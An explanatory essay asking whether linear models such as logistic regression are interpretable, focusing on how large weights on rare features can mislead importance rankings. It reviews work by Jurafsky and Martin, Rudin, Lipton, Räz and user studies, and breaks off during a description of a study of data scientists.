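# Are linear models interpretable? Reading large weights on rare features

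## What a linear model computes and what a weight says

A linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each measured property of an input by a fixed number, then adding up the results and a constant. The properties are called features, and the fixed numbers are called weights, or coefficients in statistics. A bank might score a loan application this way from income, age and existing debt, and an email provider might score a message from the words in it.

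Logistic regression is the most familiar linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Statisticians were using it by the 1960s, particularly in medicine, but it became common in language processing only in the 1990s, as Jurafsky and Martin recount in their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (2025). Anyone can print the weights of such a model and redo its sum by hand, so people often call linear models interpretable, unlike neural networks, whose millions or billions of weights act through many layers.

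### From features to a probability

Write the feature values of one input as a list x and the weights as a list w of the same length. The model's score is

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the dot stands for "multiply matching entries and add", and b is the constant. Each product wⱼxⱼ is the contribution of feature j on that input. If the feature is absent its value is zero, and so is its contribution, whatever the weight.

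The score z can be any number, so logistic regression converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid: p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, large positive scores give probabilities close to 1, and large negative scores give probabilities close to 0. The usual rule is to answer yes when p is above one half, which happens when z is above zero, and no otherwise.

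The weights have a simple meaning on a different scale. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and a little algebra on the sigmoid gives

ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b

The score is the log-odds. Raising feature j by one unit while every other feature stays the same adds wⱼ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^wⱼ. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Logistic Regression* gives the example of a weight of 0.7, which roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2. If a feature is either present or absent, going from absent to present multiplies the odds by e^wⱼ.

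Unlike its effect on the log-odds, a feature's effect on the probability depends on the rest of the input. A weight of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 whatever the starting probability, but that raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88 and a probability of 0.99 only to 0.9986.

To apply a linear model to text, someone has to choose the features, which are usually based on tokens (words or pieces of words). A bag of words gives each token in the vocabulary its own feature, whose value is either whether the token occurs in the document or how often. It ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same representation. A vocabulary can have tens of thousands of tokens, while a short review contains perhaps a hundred, so nearly all the features are zero for any one document.

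Designers can restore some of the lost word order by adding phrases as features. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) includes a classroom exercise on a spam filter with weights of −1 on "nigerian", −1 on "prince" and 4 on the phrase "nigerian prince". With no constant term, an email that contains each word once, but not together, has a score of −2 and a spam probability of 0.12. If the two words form the phrase, its weight raises the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88.

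With more than two possible labels, each feature gets one weight per label. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a three-way sentiment model, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral". It is strong evidence that the writer feels something, but it only slightly favors "positive" over "negative". Predicting the next word in a text has the same form, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible label.

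Training adjusts the weights to make the known labels of a set of examples as probable as possible under the model. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to this objective, so training produces smaller weights that fit the examples slightly less well.

### A film review, worked through

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a short film review. The reviewer calls the film hokey and its writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music and admits to enjoying it. The model has six hand-chosen features, and the textbook assumes a set of weights and a constant of 0.1.

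| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of words from a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of words from a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Whether "no" occurs | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Whether "!" occurs | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.933 |

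The contributions add up to 0.733, and the constant brings the score to 0.833. The sigmoid of 0.833 is 0.70, so the model gives the review a 70 per cent chance of being positive.

The exclamation mark has a weight of 2.0, the third largest of the six in absolute size, but it contributes nothing to this review's score because the reviewer did not use one. Deleting the feature from the model would leave the probability at exactly 0.70. If the reviewer had ended one sentence with an exclamation mark instead of a full stop, the length would have stayed the same, the score would have risen to 2.833 and the probability to 0.94. So the weight accurately describes what the model would do with a different review.

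Review length is nearly the reverse case, with the second-smallest weight and the third-largest contribution, 2.933. That contribution is measured from a log length of zero, which corresponds to a one-word review, so every realistic review gets a sizeable boost from this feature. Doubling the length adds only about 0.49 to the score. Much of the 2.933 therefore works like a second constant and does little to explain why this review came out more positive than another.

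### Three questions about importance

Jurafsky and Martin introduce a weight as a measure of "how important that input feature is" to the decision. From the weights −5.0 and 2.5, they conclude that negative words are about twice as important as positive ones. This is right per word, since one more negative word lowers the score by 5 and one more positive word raises it by 2.5. But in the review, the two groups contribute −10 and 7.5, so the negative words' total effect is only a third larger. If weight alone measured importance, the exclamation mark would also be more important than the review's length, even though the review has no exclamation mark.

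The trouble is with the word "important", which runs together three questions that have different answers.

One quantity is a feature's per-occurrence effect, which is how far the feature moves the score on an input that contains it. For a feature that is either present or absent, this effect is the weight, and for a count it is the weight times the count. The weight is therefore the right thing to read for this effect, provided the features share a sensible unit. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, a review of the many ways statisticians rank features, points out that the coefficient on a person's height grows dramatically when the unit changes from centimetres to metres. It grows a hundredfold, while the predictions stay the same. A bag of words mostly avoids this problem, since one occurrence is a natural unit for every token.

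A feature's dataset-level influence is how much it matters across a whole dataset, which depends on both its weight and how often it is present. The activation frequency of a feature is the share of inputs in a stated dataset on which it is present, meaning not zero. Researchers who study neural networks call this density. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) sets it at 0.02 in one artificial dataset, so each feature is present on about one input in fifty.

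Suppose a sentiment model has a weight of −3 on "unwatchable" and −1 on "boring". In a collection of 10,000 reviews, "unwatchable" occurs in 5 and "boring" in 800, so their activation frequencies are 0.05 per cent and 8 per cent. "Unwatchable" lowers the score three times as much as "boring" when it occurs, but it has no effect on the other 9,995 reviews. Someone who wants to know what shapes the model's output on this collection should therefore look at "boring" first, and turn to "unwatchable" to explain why the model marked one of those 5 reviews negative.

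The definition includes "in a stated dataset" because how often a feature is active depends on the data, while its weight stays the same when the model is applied to new data. On a forum where people complain about films, for example, "unwatchable" may become one of the same model's most influential features without any change to the weights.

Statisticians drew a version of this distinction decades ago. Grömping credits the political scientist Christopher Achen with separating "theoretical importance" from "level importance". Achen would use the raw coefficient to measure theoretical importance when the feature has a natural scale. Level importance is the feature's average influence on the outcome in a given situation, so it also depends on the feature's mean.

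A weight's reliability depends on how much it would change if someone trained the model on a fresh sample. The standard error is the usual estimate of this variation. In *Logistic Regression*, Molnar fits a model that uses body measurements to predict whether a Chinstrap penguin is female. Being in the heaviest group of birds rather than the lightest has a weight of −0.84 and a standard error of 1.66. Each extra millimetre of bill length has a weight of −0.53 and a standard error of 0.19.

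The heaviest group would rank above bill length by size of weight, but two standard errors either side of its weight of −0.84 span about −4.2 to 2.5. With the other measurements in the model, we therefore can't tell from these data whether belonging to the heaviest group counts for or against a bird being female. For bill length the same range is roughly −0.9 to −0.15, so at least the sign looks reliable. The units also differ, a category against a millimetre, so comparing the sizes was already questionable. The uncertainty problem is acute in text models, where the weight of a token that occurs in three training documents depends largely on those three.

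Jurafsky and Martin suggest interpreting a trained model by looking at the magnitude of each weight or by running a statistical test of whether the feature is significant. Magnitude relates to the feature's effect per occurrence, while the test mainly concerns reliability. Neither measures the feature's influence across the dataset, although rare features are usually less likely to pass the test.

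### What is in dispute

People who disagree about whether linear models are interpretable are often disagreeing about two claims at once.

The broader claim is that people can understand a linear model because they can read it. Its defenders correctly point out that the model consists only of its weights and its constant, and that every prediction splits exactly into contributions a person can check. Sceptics reply that reading the weights is not enough to understand the model. A text model may have 50,000 weights, more than anyone can hold in mind, and a person can read any one of them correctly without knowing why it has that value or how it would change if the model had different features alongside it.

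Rarity undermines the narrower claim that ranking features by weight shows what drives the model, since the token at the top of the list may affect almost no prediction. Many people rely on such rankings in practice. Grömping warns that coefficient size and test statistics, the measures researchers tend to think of first, have substantial limitations as measures of importance, and that none of the many alternatives has a convincing theoretical basis either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) found a similar problem in a very small neural network, where someone going by the raw weights can miss important connections and pick out others that never matter on real text.

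A defender of linear models can accept all of this and still reply that a weight is only the effect of a feature each time it occurs, and that anyone who wants the feature's influence across the dataset can count how often it occurs.

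## The case that linear models are interpretable

The case for interpretability starts with several useful properties that follow from a linear model's formula alone, whatever the features are and however well the model predicts.

### What the form guarantees

A linear model's prediction can be explained exactly, because the list of each feature's contribution is the calculation itself. People often explain a neural network by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates it, and the imitation can be wrong about the original. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the other 10 per cent.

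Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model fitted to its scores could put weight on race even if COMPAS does not. If the score had been a published linear model, anyone could have checked whether race was among its features.

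In a linear model, a feature also has the same effect on every input. One more occurrence of "boring" changes the score by the same amount in every review, so a person can learn the word's effect from a single example. In a neural network, "sick" might lower the score of one review and raise the score of another. In logistic regression, a feature's effect is constant on the log-odds but not on the probability.

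If a bag-of-words model's features are word counts, removing a paragraph from a review subtracts the total contribution of that paragraph's words from the score. Because the contributions add up, a reader can calculate this change without rerunning the model.

Training can also have a single answer. Logistic regression minimises a loss, which measures how improbable the model makes the known labels. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so training cannot get stuck at a minimum that is worse than another. Several sets of weights may still share the lowest loss. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together in the training data. Only the sum of their weights affects any score, so if the best sum is 4, then weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 7 and −3 all fit equally well.

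An L2 penalty adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the loss, where λ is a positive constant. For the three pairs, it adds 16λ, 8λ and 58λ, so it favours the equal split and pulls the sum somewhat below 4. The penalty makes the objective strictly convex, and a strictly convex function has at most one minimum. Two analysts with the same data, features and λ will therefore get the same weights. Two training runs of a neural network usually give different weights, if only because the network's internal units can swap places without changing the output. Fitting the linear model to a fresh sample would still change its weights.

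### Why people find linear models easy to grasp

These are facts about a formula, and showing that people can understand it takes a further argument. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) gives one in *ML interpretability*. He focuses on what he calls functional interpretability, which is how well people understand the function from inputs to outputs that a trained model computes. He sets aside how training produced the function and whether it is right about the world. On his account, people understand a function to the extent that they can grasp it, for example by working out what a change to the input would do or by picturing the function's shape.

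According to Räz, linear models do well by this standard for four reasons. Two are additivity and the constant effect of a change in an input, which no other kind of function has. The other two are that the function has a simple shape (a straight line for one input, a flat plane for two) and that each weight translates directly into how the function behaves.

Räz contrasts linear models with decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests and give one fixed answer for each route through them. A small tree is also easy to grasp, but a person has to start from the whole tree, because its behaviour in one region can't be inferred from its behaviour in another, whereas a linear model can be understood from one small piece. Räz concludes that interpretability is not a single property, but that we can say clearly what it means for a given kind of model.

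Generalised additive models, or GAMs, keep part of what makes linear models easy to grasp. A GAM replaces each product wⱼxⱼ with a curve fⱼ(xⱼ) and still adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The effect of changing one feature still doesn't depend on the values of the others, but it does depend on that feature's starting value. A year of age might matter a great deal at 20 and hardly at all at 60. A single number can no longer describe the feature's effect, so people have to plot it as a curve. Models that also multiply features together are no longer additive, though Räz thinks they stay fairly readable if each product involves only two features.

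If a bag of words records only whether each token occurs, a GAM adds nothing to a linear model. Each feature has two possible values, so its curve is two points, which a constant and a weight already describe.

Räz also answers Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist who doubts that linear models are interpretable without qualification. He accepts Lipton's point that linear models become harder to grasp as a whole as the number of inputs grows, but replies that this is true of every kind of model. He also accepts that the weights depend heavily on which features are included, but says this concerns understanding the world with a model, which is outside his subject. These are large concessions for text models, because a sentiment model with 50,000 weights has all four of his properties, yet by his own account people would still understand it rather poorly.

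### Small models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin avoids that problem by defending much smaller models. For decisions that affect someone's liberty or health, she wants institutions to use a model people can check instead of a black box with an explanation attached.

Some of Rudin's reasons are practical. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. With an open score, they could see the omission and adjust for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in from a survey. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

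She defends one form of linear model, the scoring system, which has few features and whole-number weights that a doctor or judge can add up like points. Physicians have created hundreds of them, and criminologists were using one for parole decisions in 1928. The case for having few features is partly that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

Doctors usually build these scores by hand, with a good deal of trial and error. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin developed with Berk Ustun, finds the best one directly. It minimises

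average logistic loss + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

where every weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10. Rudin shows a score for predicting rearrest within three years that came out of this procedure. It has five terms, each worth 1 point or −1.

The whole-number restriction removes the guarantee of a unique solution. Whole numbers have gaps between them, so the bowl argument no longer applies and two different scoring systems can tie for best. A defender of linear models therefore cannot use the uniqueness argument to support small scoring systems.

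However, the penalty on each term largely protects these models from the objection about rare words. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) describes an earlier version, which minimises the share of training examples the model gets wrong plus a penalty C for every term. Dropping a term can change the model's answer only on examples that contain the feature, so the term can't prevent more errors than there are such examples. If C is 0.01, every feature in the best model must therefore be present in at least 1 per cent of the training examples. This would exclude "unwatchable", which occurs in 5 reviews out of 10,000 in the earlier example.

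RiskSLIM has a looser limit of the same kind. A binary feature can change the logistic loss on one example by at most 10, so RiskSLIM will only use it if it is present in at least a fraction λ/10 of the training examples. Both limits protect by excluding rare features, including any that matter.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least when the data are structured and the features meaningful. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

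She also gives a general reason to expect this. If the data are noisy, many quite different models will be about equally accurate, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. The argument doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists in any particular case.

Recent evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for its black box and 0.900 for a GAM. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper cites this small but real gap as evidence against Rudin's position.

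Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, study models that are moved to a new setting, such as another hospital. In their simplest case, the two hospitals share a linear pattern, and a flexible model also learns a nonlinear one at the first hospital. If the nonlinear pattern has the same shape at the second hospital but only 40 per cent of the strength, the flexible model makes larger squared errors there than a linear model that ignored the pattern. Above 50 per cent, the flexible model's errors are smaller. This is a good reason to use a linear model in some settings, but it concerns prediction and would hold even if nobody could read the weights.

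Rudin's position has become more specific. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) includes a section headed "Linear Models are Too Simple". She knows of no model in healthcare or criminal justice where risk should rise linearly with age, and for most noisy problems she recommends sparse GAMs, small optimised decision trees or well-built scorecards. She treats language as a different kind of problem, where complex neural networks do better. Her defence of interpretable models therefore does not extend to a bag-of-words model with 50,000 weights.

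### What a computer can work out about a linear model

Large linear models can be defended as interpretable on different grounds, because a computer may easily answer a question that would take a person too long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this idea to test the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. For a given question about a prediction, they count one class of models as more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. They study models whose features are each either present or absent and whose output is yes or no.

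| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most k features reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some k feature values force it, whatever the rest are? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of feature values force it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
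| With some features fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes it manageable. Nobody knows a method that is always this fast for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete counting problems are probably harder still.

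Linear models do well on the first three questions because their features' contributions add up. To reverse a decision with as few changes as possible, a program calculates how far each change would push the score towards the other answer, then makes the changes in order, starting with the one that pushes it furthest. No set of k changes can push the score further than the first k. In a neural network, two changes may have no effect separately but a large effect together, so ranking them individually isn't enough.

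Suppose a sentiment model has weights of 2 on "superb", −1 on "boring" and −3 on "unwatchable", with a constant of 0.5. A review that contains only "superb" scores 2.5, so the model calls it positive. Removing "superb" would lower the score by 2, adding "boring" by 1 and adding "unwatchable" by 3. Adding "unwatchable" is the smallest change that reverses the decision, because it takes the score to −0.5. No single fact about the review guarantees a positive answer, but the presence of "superb" and the absence of "unwatchable" together do, because the score then can't fall below 1.5.

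Counting stays hard even for linear models, because it includes the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of numbers have a sum below a given total. But Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model, which is not possible for neural networks under standard assumptions. They also show that an exact count is feasible if the weights are whole numbers of modest size, as in a scoring system. With 50 features worth at most 10 points each, a program has to keep a tally for no more than 501 possible totals, instead of checking about a quadrillion combinations.

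This is good evidence that software can answer exact questions about a linear model too large for anyone to take in. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They consider only the worst case and only explanations of single decisions. Whether linear models or trees do better depends on the question.

None of the four questions takes account of how common a feature is, either. In the example, if "superb" is present and the other two words can vary, two of the four possible reviews are positive (the two without "unwatchable"), a share of 50 per cent. Reading that share as a probability assumes that "unwatchable" appears in half of all reviews. If it appears in 5 out of 10,000, as before, and is equally rare alongside "superb", the true share is 99.95 per cent. The word with the model's largest weight dominates all three answers about this review,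 although it almost never occurs.

### From visible weights to important features

The arguments so far support the claim that people can see a linear model's weights and work out exactly what those weights do. Many writers also claim that a larger weight marks a more important feature, often without noting that this is a different and stronger claim.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a linear model "directly interpretable through feature importance" and equates a feature's importance with its weight. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write that the size and sign of a coefficient describe "the degree and direction" of a feature's influence on the prediction. They also list complications, including correlated features, mismatched scales and inputs that mean little to a person, such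 as single pixels, but they do not list rarity.

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026), a critical study written with physics in mind, explains the reasoning behind the stronger claim. Each feature has exactly one weight, so the weight seems to provide "a simple measure of feature importance". The study gives this as the main reason people regard linear models as interpretable. If that is right, many people accept the weaker claim because they already believe the stronger one.

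The structural arguments can't support the stronger claim when "important" means having influence across a whole dataset. The same word can have little influence in one collection and a great deal in another, as with "unwatchable" on the forum for complaints about films. The same model's explanations are exact in both collections, and the easy questions about it are easy in both, so we can't infer the word's influence in either collection from these properties.

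Uniqueness doesn't help, since the one best set of weights may include a large weight on a rare word. The constant effect of a feature comes closest to helping, because it means that a larger weight has a larger effect each time the feature occurs. Ustun and Rudin rely on this when they recommend comparing coefficients to gauge the relative influence of inputs. In a scoring system with five yes-or-no features, all reasonably common, the comparison is unlikely to be badly misleading. It is much riskier in a bag-of-words model, where one token can be thousands of times as common as another.

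Careful defenders make only the weaker claim. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a system that builds a new linear score for each case it predicts. The paper promotes the system as giving users additive contributions directly, without a separate explanation method. It describes the coefficients only as contributions to the score for that case, and warns readers not to treat them as evidence of causation.

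Rudin recommends interpretable models for making predictions. To find out which variables matter in the process that produced the data, she recommends methods that do not depend on any single model or its weights.

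## The case that linear form is not enough

Most critics of linear models accept that every prediction splits exactly into contributions, but doubt that this makes a model interpretable. People often use that word without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) examined how researchers used it and found that they wanted interpretability for different, sometimes conflicting reasons and attributed it to very different properties of models. He concluded that the word covers several ideas, and that a claim about interpretability means little until its author says which is meant.

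### Three senses of transparency

Lipton calls a model transparent if people understand how it works. This can mean understanding the whole model, its parts or its training, and linear models meet these three standards to very different degrees.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that he thinks the ambiguity covers only a few orders of magnitude. A person could easily simulate the six-feature film review model, but not a model with tens of thousands of features in every sum. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

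Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to run a model on an input and to work out how its prediction would change after a small change to the input. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. This objection is about the model's size and, as Räz replied, applies to every kind of model.

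The objection about size also applies less to text models than you might expect from their 50,000 weights. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be far larger than the path any one prediction takes through it, so a person might be able to follow the prediction but not the whole tree. Similarly, a bag-of-words model needs only 100 of its weights for a review with 100 different words, and a patient person could look them up and add them. A small neural network typically uses nearly all its weights on every input. People can therefore check a single prediction from the text model even though it is too large to understand as a whole.

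Lipton's second sense, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Linear models fail this requirement when their features are heavily engineered, and Lipton thinks they often need such features to compete with neural networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. In his work with colleagues on medical time series, linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with features that were hard to explain. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a bag-of-words model because its features are words, though using words as features usually makes it less accurate.

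The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Lipton agrees that linear models are better in this sense, since we know the shape of the loss and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. This is a slight overstatement, because without a penalty the solution may not be unique, as with "Hong" and "Kong". Knowing that the solution is unique also doesn't help anyone understand what it means.

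### A weight that changes sign

Even when the features are easy to understand, the weights may not be. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. This can happen if vulnerable people are more likely than others both to get vaccinated and to catch flu.

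| Group | Vaccinated | Of these, caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of these, caught flu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 300 | 100 (33%) |
| Others | 250 | 10 (4%) | 1,300 | 100 (8%) |
| Everyone | 1,250 | 210 (17%) | 1,600 | 200 (12.5%) |

Within each group, vaccination halves the odds of flu. A logistic regression with features for vaccination and vulnerability therefore gives vaccination a weight of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the analyst leaves vulnerability out, the weight depends only on the bottom row. In that row, the odds of flu are 1.41 times as high for vaccinated people, so the weight becomes +0.35.

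Both weights are correct for their own models. If we know only that someone in this population had the vaccine, we should expect a higher risk of flu. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the vaccine causes flu. A neural network trained without the vulnerability feature would also predict a higher risk for vaccinated people, so the missing feature is a problem for any model. Still, a linear model makes the mistake more tempting, because it puts a single signed number next to the word "vaccination".

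Lipton also uses credit scores to illustrate the gap between a model and the world. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. One of the model's features is a borrower's debt ratio, which people can improve by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. A borrower who knows the weight can correctly predict that the score will rise, even though their ability to repay hasn't changed. This is a problem for any predictive model, but readable weights at least make it easier to notice.

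### Which later objections are about linear models?

Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, object to calling linear models interpretable unconditionally. They think people who do so are confusing interpretability with easy arithmetic. A model that relies on a spurious pattern can be as simple as a good one, and being able to compute its output gives nobody a reason to trust it. They illustrate this with an imaginary rule that diagnoses cancer when

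0.3 × (tumour size in mm²) + 0.4 × (shape measure) + 0.5 × (% growth since the last test) > 10

Weights depend on units, as in Grömping's example of height, so a weight of 0.5 on growth and 0.3 on size doesn't mean that growth matters more. If size were measured in square centimetres, its weight would be 30 and the ranking would reverse. Huber and colleagues call an explanation that adds up such different quantities a "quasi-explanation", and doubt that anyone would have surgery because of one.

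The critics are right that ranking features by weight is worthless. But contributions don't change with the units. A tumour of 20 mm² contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6, and if its size is given in square centimetres, it contributes 30 × 0.2 = 6. The objection is mainly about reading weights. In a decision tree, a test for "larger than 20 mm²" would become "larger than 0.2 cm²", and nobody would conclude that size had become less important.

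Huber and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that the sum itself has no meaning. They say we can add apples and oranges once we count both as fruit, and weights similarly convert different features to a common unit. In a model of apartment prices, a weight in dollars per bathroom and another in dollars per square foot both produce contributions in dollars. In logistic regression, every contribution is in log-odds. The cancer rule looks arbitrary partly because its score has no such unit, only a cut-off of 10. Huber and colleagues accept that weights can be meaningful when all features measure the same kind of thing, such as the brightness of pixels. Word counts seem to meet that condition too.

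Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, list eight difficulties and recommend treating simple and complex models equally when explaining them. Two of the eight seem to be mistakes.

A linear model can explain individual cases, such as why a bank rejected someone's mortgage application. One argument against this is that a coefficient is an average over the training data. Training does use all the data, but the finished model applies the same coefficients to everyone, so multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own figure gives that applicant's exact contributions. The bank still has to choose a sensible comparison, such as a typical successful applicant, because otherwise the contribution from income is measured from an income of zero.

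The other claim is that these models do not show how features contribute to each class. With two classes, a weight in favour of one counts equally against the other, but with more than two, each class has its own weights.

Three of the difficulties would arise with almost any model:

- Users may misread uncertainty. Salih and Wang warn that a narrow confidence interval does not prove that an estimate is precise, but most neural networks provide no interval for each weight in the first place.
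- A model can be unfair to minorities. Seeing how it treats them is a different matter from treating them fairly.
- Background factors such as age and sex are hard to handle. If analysts remove the effect of sex from the other features before training, they can no longer see how the model would behave for men and women separately.

Scaling is more of a problem for linear models, because people want to read their weights. Analysts often standardise a feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so its weight describes a change of one standard deviation instead of one year or one dollar. But anyone who kept the standard deviation can recover the original weight by dividing by it. If the standardised weight on age is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 10 years, the original weight is 0.05 per year.

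Another of the eight, correlation between features, is a serious problem for anyone interpreting weights separately. The last is the assumption of linearity, which Salih and Wang illustrate with hotel bookings in a European tourist city. Bookings might rise with temperature until midsummer and then fall. A straight line fitted to these data could be nearly flat, and a reader would conclude from its small weight that temperature hardly matters. The weight would correctly describe a model that is wrong about how bookings vary with temperature. This objection applies to linear models in particular, since a GAM could show the rise and fall as a curve.

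### What people do when they can see the weights

These arguments concern what a careful person could learn from a linear model, but many users are neither careful nor trained. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately describes how the model works, from a plausible one, which fits the user's understanding of it. They have no doubt that a linear model's weights are faithful if the features are normalised. But they think the term "intrinsically interpretable" is often misleading, because the weights may mean little to someone without training.

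*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives earlier evidence on this from experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. In the main design, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. Some participants had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions.

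The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers gave the larger model the same bathroom weight, floor-area weight and constant as the smaller one. They also chose ten typical test apartments for which both models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Because the predictions were the same for everyone, differences in people's answers on these apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

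Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see two weights guessed best, and those who could see eight guessed worse than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned to compare eight weights with none, but they found the same pattern in both of their first two experiments. So eight visible weights were already too many, at least for members of the public doing a quick online task.

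Next, participants saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers expected people to follow the small, visible model more closely than the large, hidden one, but they found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on typical apartments people's estimates were less accurate on average than the model's. In the first experiment, people with the small, visible model said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it significantly more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

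The most surprising result concerned the models' mistakes. Neither model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both overpriced small apartments with several bathrooms. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million for a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, for which both models predicted about $1.5 million. They then compared how far people's estimates differed from this inflated price.

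| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about the odd layout | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

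In the first two experiments, the effect was not significant for the less unusual apartment with two bathrooms.

The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. They also considered whether guessing the inflated price had pulled people's own estimates upwards, since people who saw the weights guessed it more accurately in the first two experiments. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and the visible weights still did harm when there was no warning, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation.

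This counts against Rudin's hope that judges with an open risk score would notice what it leaves out and adjust for it. People who saw the two-feature model's weights could see that it ignored bedrooms, yet they adjusted less than people who could not see the weights. Judges might do better, since they know more about sentencing than most online participants know about Manhattan apartments, but we shouldn't assume they would.

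The experiments do not show that linear models are worse than other kinds, because every participant who had a model had a linear one. A screen full of a neural network's weights would presumably be no help either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their trick apartments by reading the weights. They could easily see that adding $350,000 for each bathroom would produce absurd prices, and they say such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. Visible weights therefore helped experts who were looking for mistakes, even though they hindered members of the public who were trying to price an apartment.

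### Professional users

Experts don't always look for mistakes, though. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM, and the other five had a more complex model and SHAP, a tool that divides each prediction into contributions from the features.

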